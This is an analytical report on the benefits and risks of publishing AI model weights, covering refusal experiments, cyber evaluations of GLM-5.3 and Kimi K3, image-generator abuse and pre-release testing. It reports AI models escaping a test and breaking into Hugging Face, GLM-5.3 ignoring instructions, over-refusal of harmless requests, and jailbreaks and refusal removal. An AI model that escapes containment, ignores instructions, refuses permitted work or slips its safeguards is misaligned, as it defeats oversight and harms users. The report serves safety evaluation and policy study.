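*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, September 2026) shows what researchers can do with published weights. The researchers gave 17 open-weight models 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, sending each request once on its own and once with a plain white image. They tested five of the models both with and without reasoning before the answer, which made 22 settings in all.

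The researchers wanted to know whether the picture made a model better at spotting harm or just more inclined to refuse. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and larger shares give larger values. They then calculated two quantities:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

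A high $d'$ means that the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones well. A lower refusal threshold, $c$, means that the model refuses more requests of both kinds.

Without an image, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones, which gives a $d'$ of 1.54 and a $c$ of −0.52. With the white image, it refused 96.8% of the harmful requests and 74.1% of the harmless ones, so $d'$ fell to 1.21 and $c$ to −1.25. The image made the model much more prone to refuse and slightly worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

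The threshold moved clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in ten and looser in seven. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of the harmful requests without the image and 29.3% with it. Two fairly recent models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, showed no clear shift. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as the image, so for many of the other models, a safety score based on text alone would be wrong once a user attached any picture.

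A researcher could try the first part of this experiment on a hosted model, although a filter might confuse the results. The next part needed the weights. In one model, the researchers measured how the white image changed the internal signals, then added that change to requests that had no image. Refusals rose by 21 in 100. When they removed the change from requests that did have an image, refusals fell by 17 in 100. A random change of the same size had neither effect. This is good evidence that the change causes refusals in that model, but it doesn't show that the same is true of others.

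The result contradicts an earlier study of ten open models, which concluded that refusals depend mainly on the text. Both teams used models that anyone can download, so a third team can repeat both experiments and find out why the results differ.

### Inside the refusal, and inside the eye

*V-DEAL* (2026), another study of multimodal models, examines video. It identifies the pattern of internal signals associated with refusal in each of six models and measures how strongly different inputs produce it. Harmful footage paired with a harmless-sounding question usually produced a weaker refusal signal than an openly harmful written question. The paper concludes that the models often detect the danger in a video but do not refuse. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about still images using a different method, which makes both results more convincing.

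Published weights also let researchers study the parts of a model. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) examined how preference training affects the encoder that processes images. They built models from published language models and encoders, then trained one copy of each in the ordinary way on good answers and another with DPO, a form of preference training, using the same 20,000 examples. With one of the encoders, DPO scored 4.2 percentage points higher on questions about charts and printed text, but the two methods were nearly equal on questions that depended mostly on general knowledge.

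To find out whether the encoder itself had improved, they detached it and tested it on ImageNet, a standard test of naming what is in a photograph. The encoder from a DPO-trained model scored 1.83 points higher in one comparison and 1.96 in another. Preference training had therefore changed how the model processed pictures as well as which answers it favoured. DPO had an advantage, because it learns from a rejected answer as well as a good one and so got more information from the same number of examples. The tests measured vision, not safety, but the published parts are enough to test whether safety tuning changes an encoder in the same way.

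### Checking what a developer says

Developers mostly test their own models, and readers have to trust the results unless someone else can repeat the tests. Thinking Machines Lab says it tested versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without its safeguards. It concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond what other open-weight models already posed, but the model card doesn't include the scores behind that conclusion. Because the weights are public, an independent laboratory with the hardware can suppress the refusals itself and measure what the model can do.

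An outsider can't check everything this way. The model card also says the company may have filtered some of the training data for safety, and without the data nobody can tell what it removed. For this reason, Casper and colleagues argue that developers need to be open about their methods and evaluations, not only their weights.

Tests of tampering depend on published weights more than any other kind of safety research. The 21-model comparison, the safety-gap measurements and the experiments on filtered training data all involved retraining or editing models. Without open weights there would be less need for such tests, so counting all of this work as a benefit of publication would be circular. Some of it is also useful for closed models, because their developers sell fine-tuning and their weights can be stolen.

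The same access helps people looking for ways to break models. Miller and colleagues describe a team that used a multimodal model's weights to design pictures that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. Publishing such an attack helps developers defend against it but also gives others a method to copy.

### Would vetted access do as well?

A developer could avoid an irreversible release by keeping its weights private and letting approved researchers study the model on its servers. This could also give researchers access to the strongest models, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

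Technically, such access could support most of the work described above. A provider could keep one version unchanged, promise to run it for some years, switch off the filters and hidden instructions, and let researchers read and change internal signals. It could also let them retrain a private copy and delete it afterwards.

In practice, providers offer much less than that. Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that let users choose an exact version and also guaranteed lasting access to it. Miller and colleagues note that providers of commercial fine-tuning tell customers little or nothing about how the training works, which limits what a scientist can conclude from it. Few researchers seem to find these services useful. In their main sample of papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3, Miller and colleagues found none in which researchers fine-tuned a closed model. They found eight in a separate search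 for papers on older OpenAI models.

Anyone can buy these services, so they are an imperfect guide to what a programme for approved researchers could do. But such a programme would probably face a similar obstacle. Miller and colleagues point out that deeper access exposes more of a company's intellectual property, which gives it a reason to keep access narrow. A company also has little reason to help someone who expects to find an embarrassing flaw.

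Somebody would have to choose who gets access. Researchers at American organisations contributed to 64% of the papers in Miller and colleagues' sample, and those at Chinese organisations to 38%. An American company that vetted applicants might well turn away many researchers at Chinese organisations. Students and people without an institution would probably also struggle to qualify. Replication would require approval for a second team too, perhaps years later and with the aim of proving the first one wrong.

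Open weights also exclude people who lack the hardware to run them. Dong and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how unevenly the use of each kind of model is spread across institutions. The index is 0 if every institution has an equal share and approaches 1 if one institution has nearly everything. In 2026 it was 0.82 to 0.83 for both closed models and small open ones, but 0.90 for open models with more than 70 billion parameters. Countries whose researchers relied more on open-weight models also tended to be richer, while the use of closed models was the least correlated with wealth. These are only correlations, but a plausible explanation is that poor universities can pay for a few thousand prompts more easily than for the hardware to run a large model.

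Vetted access and open weights suit different work. Good vetted access would probably be better for finding out what the most capable models can do, since it would offer stronger models and researchers wouldn't have to own the machines. The access now on sale is a poor substitute for open weights when researchers want to explain how safety tuning works or check one another's results. Researchers didn't have to apply to DeepSeek to use R1, a text-only model, and Casper and colleagues say its release made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time.

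### Private data, neglected languages and security work

Most people who download a model aren't studying it. One common reason for running a model locally is to keep data private. A hospital, for example, can use one on patient records without sending them to another company. A local model also works without an internet connection, such as on a ship. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) summarises a report by WIRED magazine that the American armed forces and their contractors were interested in OpenAI's text-only open models because they could run them securely offline and customise them. This is evidence of demand from buyers with very strict requirements, but not of how well the models have worked for them.

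Open weights also let people teach a model what its developer left out, without training a new one from scratch. Miller and colleagues describe researchers who continued training two text-only models, improving GPT-2 in Spanish and Llama 2 in Chinese. Researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry problems, and one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks.

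Spanish and Chinese have hundreds of millions of speakers, so these examples are weak evidence about small languages, which have much less text to train on. Apertus, whose first version was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, is a better test. Xu and colleagues report that version 1.5 is competitive with other fully open multimodal models at understanding speech and pictures, and that transcribing less widely recorded languages is among its strengths. Specialised systems are still better at transcribing English. A public project that doesn't need to sell its model can work on languages that a company might consider unprofitable, and others can then build on its weights.

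Tse and colleagues write that security teams can inspect and adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own machines to look for software flaws or respond to a break-in. A company under attack may not want to send its code and logs to an outside provider, and it needs a model that won't refuse to analyse malicious software halfway through the work, as a hosted one might. Tse and colleagues don't say how many attacks such uses have prevented.

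## What harm has followed from published weights, and how much would have happened anyway?

Evidence of harm from open weights is as patchy as evidence of the benefits, because security teams seldom publish the attacks they prevented and criminals disclose even less about the ones they carried out. Judging a release requires an estimate of its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Even a full list of harms would not provide that estimate, because people forged photographs and broke into computers long before AI could help them, and closed models can now help with both.

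### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to estimate how much harm a release adds in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The analyst starts with a specific threat, such as fraudsters writing convincing emails in a language they don't speak, because "crime" is too broad to measure. The analyst next finds out how far existing tools allow that threat and how well existing defences, such as spam filters, stop it. The last step is to ask what the release adds and whether the defences could adapt.

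If $H_1$ is the expected harm with the release and $H_0$ is the expected harm without it, the marginal risk is:

$$M = H_1 - H_0$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals commit 100 frauds a year with existing tools and would commit 130 a year with a newly published model. The release adds 30 frauds a year, even if the criminals use the model for all 130. If another developer would have published an equally good model six months later, the increase would have started then anyway, so the release adds only 15 frauds in total.

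This reasoning can make every release look harmless. If ten developers publish models one after another, and each model raises the harm by 10% over the one before, each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they multiply the harm by $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6. Thinking Machines Lab used a comparison of this kind when it concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond other open-weight models. That conclusion may well be right, but the comparison doesn't measure how much risk open-weight models add in total.

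Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for intimate images made without the subject's consent. Their judgement about intimate images has held up well, but they assessed the software threat before any model could build a sophisticated attack by itself.

### Sexual images of children, and of people who never agreed to them

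The best-documented harm from published weights comes from image generators, which are multimodal because they turn text into pictures. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds sexual images of children and gets them taken down, counted 20,254 AI-made images on a single dark-web forum in one month of 2023. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be illegal in Britain. They found more than 3,500 new illegal images when they returned to the forum in 2024. The IWF also confirmed 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

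These counts depend on where analysts looked and how much time they had, so they are a poor guide to how many people make such material. But extra searching is unlikely to explain a rise as steep as 13 to 3,440, which came as video generators were improving quickly.

The IWF's totals don't show which model made each image, and an analyst usually can't tell from the picture. The case against open weights therefore rests on other evidence, such as what offenders write to each other and which files they share. That case includes the finding, reported by Casper and colleagues, that modified open-weight generators are the most common tools. Offenders also have a reason to prefer a generator on their own computer, since no host can report them to the police.

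On harm to adults, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants built to imitate identifiable people, 96% of them women. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times. The labels on many suggested they were for making sexual images, but not all were, and the download counts don't show how many images people made or whom those images hurt.

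Some of this harm would have happened without published weights. People with editing skills could already paste one person's face onto another's body, and a careless host can do harm on a very large scale with a closed model. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that users of Grok, a chatbot hosted by Elon Musk's company xAI, made about three million sexualised images of people in eleven days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. These totals aren't comparable with the IWF's, because "sexualised" is a much wider category than the illegal material the IWF counts.

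xAI could restrict the feature once the outcry began, and it did. No developer can do that to an image generator that people have downloaded.

Existing defences also work better against known abuse images than newly generated ones. Internet companies recognise known images by comparing each upload with a list of digital fingerprints. A newly generated image isn't on the list until somebody finds it and adds it, and a generator can make new images faster than analysts can look at them. Investigators also have to work out whether the child in a picture is real and needs help, which takes time away from helping real children.

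This is good evidence that published image generators added a great deal of harm. Forging a picture used to take skill and time, and the generators removed both limits while leaving no host who could notice misuse. The evidence is much weaker on how much harm the next release would add. Old generators stay in circulation permanently, so a new one adds little harm if it makes similar pictures, but could add a lot if it makes noticeably better pictures or longer videos.

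The evidence also concerns the effects of publishing weights rather than of removing safety tuning. Most of these generators never had the kind of RLHF that trains a chat model to refuse, and some early ones relied on a separate filter that users could leave out. Inkling accepts images but outputs only text, so it can't produce an abusive picture on its own.

### Break-ins on a practice network

For cyberattacks, by contrast, testers have measured in some detail what open-weight models can do, but hardly anyone has measured the resulting harm.

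In July 2026, a few days before Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. It gets credit for every stage it reaches, the last of which is running code of the attacker's choice on the target.

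The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

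| Model | Weights | Average steps reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Published | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Published | 17 | 1 |
| Best closed models | Private | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the top two |

One success in ten is enough for an attacker who can try again. But the practice network has no defenders, has no penalty for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a way through. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The test doesn't show that it could get through a bank's defences.

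The testers left Kimi K3's safeguards in place, but these did not stop it from attempting any of this. The closed American models ran with their safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't hide their ability. The table is therefore a fair comparison of skill but not of what a criminal can get, because an ordinary customer of a closed model has to get past its safeguards first. An estimate of marginal risk should compare Kimi K3 with what a criminal could already use freely. GLM-5.2 is the obvious candidate, and Kimi K3 got six steps further.

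### What a lag of four to seven months means

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It measures the lag as the time between the release of an open model and that of the closed model it roughly matches. On 70 short tasks, such as taking apart an unfamiliar program to see how it works, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On practice networks, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

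UK AISI treats the practice networks as the weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also says the open models would probably have scored slightly higher with more effort to get the best out of them. CAISI (2026) separately found GLM-5.2's cyber ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, so the four-month figure doesn't rest on one laboratory's tests alone.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw in February, careful companies have until about June or September to find and fix their own before anyone can download a model that does the same. Anthropic used this time with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and described as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits by itself. It gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But a fix helps only those who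 install it, and many organisations take longer than seven months to do so.

An open-weight model can also be cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the practice network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Claude. These prices are for hosted versions, where a provider could still notice the misuse. An attacker who wanted to avoid this would have to pay for hardware.

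### GLM-5.3

When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use the time to run tests and strengthen controls, while selected security partners tried the model in controlled settings. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

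Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring work only where Z.AI runs the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people used or changed the weights once they were public. Before it published the weights, Z.AI presented the release as a help to defenders and said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

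GLM-5.3 is text-only. Z.AI made it by training GLM-5.2 further, with no new pretraining, and rewarded it for finding flaws in practice environments. Its ability to exploit flaws also rose more than the company had aimed for, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The table gives Z.AI's reported ExploitBench scores.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score |
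|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Published in June 2026 | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Published in July 2026 | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Published after the August delay | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Private | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Private | 78.0% |

The scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 agree with the two governments' scores, which makes Z.AI's figure for its own model easier to believe. On another test, which only requires finding and confirming flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of both closed models. It was much further behind when it had to build working attacks within a time limit. In six hours it completed 130 exploit tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

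Outside testers mostly confirmed the improvement. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In its assessment of 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

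Anthropic published the most critical assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. It reported that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build an exploit (12.2%), compared with 56 (13.7%) for Anthropic's own restricted model, a difference too small to rank them. The researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increases what malicious people can do, but said defenders can benefit too.

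Anthropic sells closed models in competition with Z.AI, and it had held back one of its own models for the reasons it says Z.AI neglected. An article showing that open release is dangerous and that Claude's safeguards work is good for Anthropic's business, and Anthropic chose the tests. But the finding about GLM-5.3's ability doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, because Irregular and two governments found much the same. The American government has its own reasons to be wary of a Chinese model, but Japan's tests and Z.AI's own figures also support the finding.

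The comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret. It measures how easily a person can get the model to help by prompting it, but someone with the weights doesn't have to rely on prompts. If Z.AI had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse as firmly as Claude, an expert could probably still have removed the refusals, as one did with Kimi K2.5, and shared the altered copy. So most of the risk that Fasano and colleagues attribute to lax safeguards seems to come from publishing the weights of such a capable model.

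GLM-5.3's release is also evidence about how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. UK AISI estimated the lag before the release and warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in April. By Anthropic's count, GLM-5.3 came close to repeating it about four months later, at the short end of the range. In July, Kimi K3 had failed to complete a single exploit, which suggested that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* still cited that failure as reassurance, but within a month GLM-5.3 had made it outdated as evidence about open models in general.

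Z.AI also published a smaller multimodal version, GLM-5.3 Flash, but the results above are for the text-only model. All of these cyber tests use text and code, so they don't show whether being able to read a screenshot or a network diagram would help an attacker.

### What the release added for an attacker

Before August 2026, attackers could already download GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, try to get past the safeguards of closed models, or buy stolen passwords and ready-made attack programs from other criminals. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that hackers were discussing GLM-5.2 on Russian-language forums, but that the AI-made exploits seen in real attacks were still poor.

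Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task limits most of the criminal economy. Saxe thinks a private AI agent could change that economy by helping with many tasks at once, so that one person could manage several agents as they break into a network and spread through it. Privacy is central to this argument because, although criminals can already run such agents on closed models, they risk losing their accounts and leaving a record with the provider. If Saxe is right, tests of exploit-writing miss much of what a release adds, because they measure one task and not the advantage of being unwatched.

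Hardware limits how many people get that advantage. At half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters take up about 377 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. A criminal group could rent the necessary chips, perhaps with a stolen card, and a government could buy them. A teenager with a laptop would have to use someone else's server, whose owner could cut them off.

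Published models can also help people find weaknesses in closed ones, because an attack developed on a published model sometimes works on a closed one.

Some of the added risk would have arrived anyway. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, and Z.AI needed only further training to turn them into GLM-5.3, so another well-funded group could have tried the same. Other developers were also improving their own models. Z.AI may therefore have only brought the danger forward by months. Those months still matter if defenders are using them to repair software. This is also the best argument for the two-week delay, although two weeks is very little time to fix a thousand serious flaws.

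A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on stronger defences. The attempt will probably fail in the long run, given how quickly open-weight models have caught up. Delay can still be worthwhile, because stronger defences take time to build.

### No attack traced to GLM-5.3

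In October 2026 Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and prominent supporter of open models, replied to the warnings by pointing out that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The weights had been downloadable for less than two months by then.

The incidents reported that summer don't establish that published weights caused harm. In August the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported this in the week Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, when the weights weren't yet public, so the attackers can't have downloaded that model. "Open-source agents" may also refer to the software that directs a model, which can run on open or closed weights. In another case, OpenAI's closed models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which then used GLM-5.2 to investigate because American models refused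 to help.

Known cases are a biased sample, so they don't show that closed models are the greater danger. When attackers used Claude in an espionage campaign, their requests passed through Anthropic's servers, so the company could describe the campaign. When attackers run a model on their own machines, investigators see only the evidence on the victim's side, such as malicious code or a stolen password, which rarely shows whether the attackers used a model or which one. Victims may also not want publicity, and an investigation can take months.

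A small calculation shows how little the silence reveals. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that criminals are making serious use of a published model and that they aren't. If they are, suppose there is still an 80% chance that nobody has publicly traced an attack to the model so far. If they aren't, the chance is 100%. Hearing that nobody has traced one should then lower the probability of serious misuse from 50% to:

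$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 44\%$$

For a hosted model with good monitoring, the chance of missing serious misuse might be only 30%, and the same lack of reports would lower the probability that it had occurred to 23%. These percentages are invented, but misuse of open models really is harder to detect. Lambert's observation gives reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 set off a large, obvious wave of attacks in its first weeks, but little reason to doubt that it was misused in less visible ways.

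The lack of reported attacks isn't evidence that attacks are happening unseen either. There would be no reports whether the attacks were hidden or absent, so anyone who claims they are hidden needs other evidence. For example, police might find the weights on a suspect's machine, or security firms might find that attackers had begun to exploit newly announced flaws much sooner than before. The second finding would show that attackers had become faster, but investigators would still have to separate the effect of open-weight models from that of closed ones.

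## How should a lab test a model and decide whether to publish it?

Because a release can't be undone and later misuse is hard to see, a developer has to do most of its safety work before publishing the weights. It can test the model in the form it will ship, retrain a copy as an attacker would, compare the results with those of models people can already download, and then decide how widely to release it. Few developers have done all of this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's proposed standards for testing such models, and most met none.

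Inkling came out after that review. It is a useful case because it accepts text, images and audio, and because its developer also tested versions trained not to refuse.

### Testing the model as it will ship

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three sets of internal tests that Thinking Machines Lab ran on its Inkling model. The first covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured what Inkling knows and whether it can apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered misuse more broadly, including harmful tasks carried out with software tools. The third gave the model harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, as text, images and audio. The look-alikes check for needless refusals.

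The company reports that Inkling's results were in line with those of other open-weight models on all three sets, but it gives no separate scores for text, images and audio. This omission matters for a multimodal model because an average over all inputs can hide a weakness in one type. In the white-image experiment, for example, adding a blank picture made some models refuse far more and others far less.

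Thinking Machines Lab also looked at harms that don't require a malicious user. It tested whether Inkling flatters people, encourages them to depend on it emotionally or agrees with their delusions. Outside testers held long conversations with the model to find problems that a single question would miss.

Four outside organisations had early access to the model, each with its own subject.

| Tester | What it looked for |
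|---|---|
| Scale AI | Answers that break the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Harm to vulnerable users, including self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Where safeguards were the issue, the company says, they found none meaningfully weaker than those of such models. This is the company's own summary, and the standard is modest, since other open-weight models' safeguards are easy to remove. The company also doesn't say whether any of the four testers could retrain the model or only talk to it, which is an important difference. The UK AI Security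 Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names audits with full access to the model and filtering of the training data as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk.

### Refusing the harmful and answering the harmless

The company did publish scores on two safety benchmarks that use written prompts. On StrongREJECT, Inkling and the eight comparison models all scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, so the test barely separates them. FORTRESS is more informative because it scores adversarial and harmless requests separately. Higher is better in both columns.

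| Model | Weights | Adversarial requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Published | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Inkling-Small | Published | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | Published | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Published | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Published | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Private | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Private | 96.0% | 55.1% |

Claude Fable 5 has the best score on adversarial requests and by far the worst on harmless ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the reverse. A developer who reported only the adversarial score could get a perfect result by training a model to refuse everything. Refusing adversarial requests and answering harmless ones don't have to conflict, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol beats Inkling on both. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling both score 98.6% on StrongREJECT but differ by 42 points on the adversarial requests in FORTRESS, so a good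 score on one safety test is a poor guide to how a model will do on a harder one.

The first column matters less for a decision about publishing weights than it would for a hosted model, because an attacker can retrain the model until the score is close to zero. The column measures how the model behaves for people who don't modify it, such as a company that builds it into a product or a teenager who downloads it and doesn't know how to change it. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the weights it listed from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba.

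### Building the attacker's version first

OpenAI did the most detailed published study of this kind before it released the text-only gpt-oss in August 2025. Until then, developers had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that refusal rates describe only the released version of a model, so they made the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss they could.

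They imagined an attacker with expertise in training models, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build an equally good model from scratch. This is a demanding assumption, because such an attacker could spend a substantial fraction of what the original training cost. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about $6.3 million at the $3 an hour assumed earlier.

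The researchers first trained the larger model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained it further to produce a biology version, which could search the web, and a cybersecurity version, which was trained on puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared both versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

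The retraining made a large difference in biology. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the model as released scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline. Some of the gain on the biology tests came from new skill and the rest from the model no longer refusing.

The retrained model was still worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of the practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On these, the model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1.

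The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity. The model's improvement on professional-level puzzles was smaller than the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, which practice on hacking puzzles did not fix. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

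OpenAI's internal safety group concluded from these results that even the retrained gpt-oss fell short of the company's "High" capability threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. They also wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to publish.

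OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. Their advice led to a new test of laboratory troubleshooting whose questions had never been online. OpenAI declined to run every test with a setup that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little improvement.

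This study is also a source for the gpt-oss filtering result. OpenAI roughly halved several kinds of biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

### What Inkling's developer did, and what Meta left out

When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. Inkling is a later example. Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran its weapons and cyberattack tests on them. These versions seem to be the "refusal-suppressed variants" mentioned in the model card. The company reports that the fine-tuned versions gave no new help with such tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight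 models.

This covers only half of what OpenAI did. Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply, but not training them to be better at biology or hacking. Removing refusals shows what a model can already do. An attacker with money and data would try to add capabilities, and Inkling's permissive licence and the company's fine-tuning service are meant to make further training easy. Thinking Machines also doesn't say in its published account whether it tested the versions without refusals on images or sound. OpenAI noted that gpt-oss's lack of vision limits its use in laboratory work that depends on sight. Inkling doesn't have that limit, so written tests alone could underestimate the help it might give.

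Meta tested Code World Model, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that writes and reasons about code, more narrowly. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that Meta did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Meta also left out multimodal tasks.

Leaving out images matters little for a model that works with text and code. The assumption about attackers is much harder to accept, because people without expertise can download a copy whose refusals someone else has removed. Meta also noticed that the models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a hacking challenge instead of attempting it. It thought safety training might be the cause, so its scores may partly reflect that training rather than ability.

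Code World Model solved 10 of 40 professional hacking challenges, while three open-weight rivals solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks. That is probably right for a model of this size and ability, but the evidence would be stronger if Meta had retrained the model, which it says it plans to do in future assessments.

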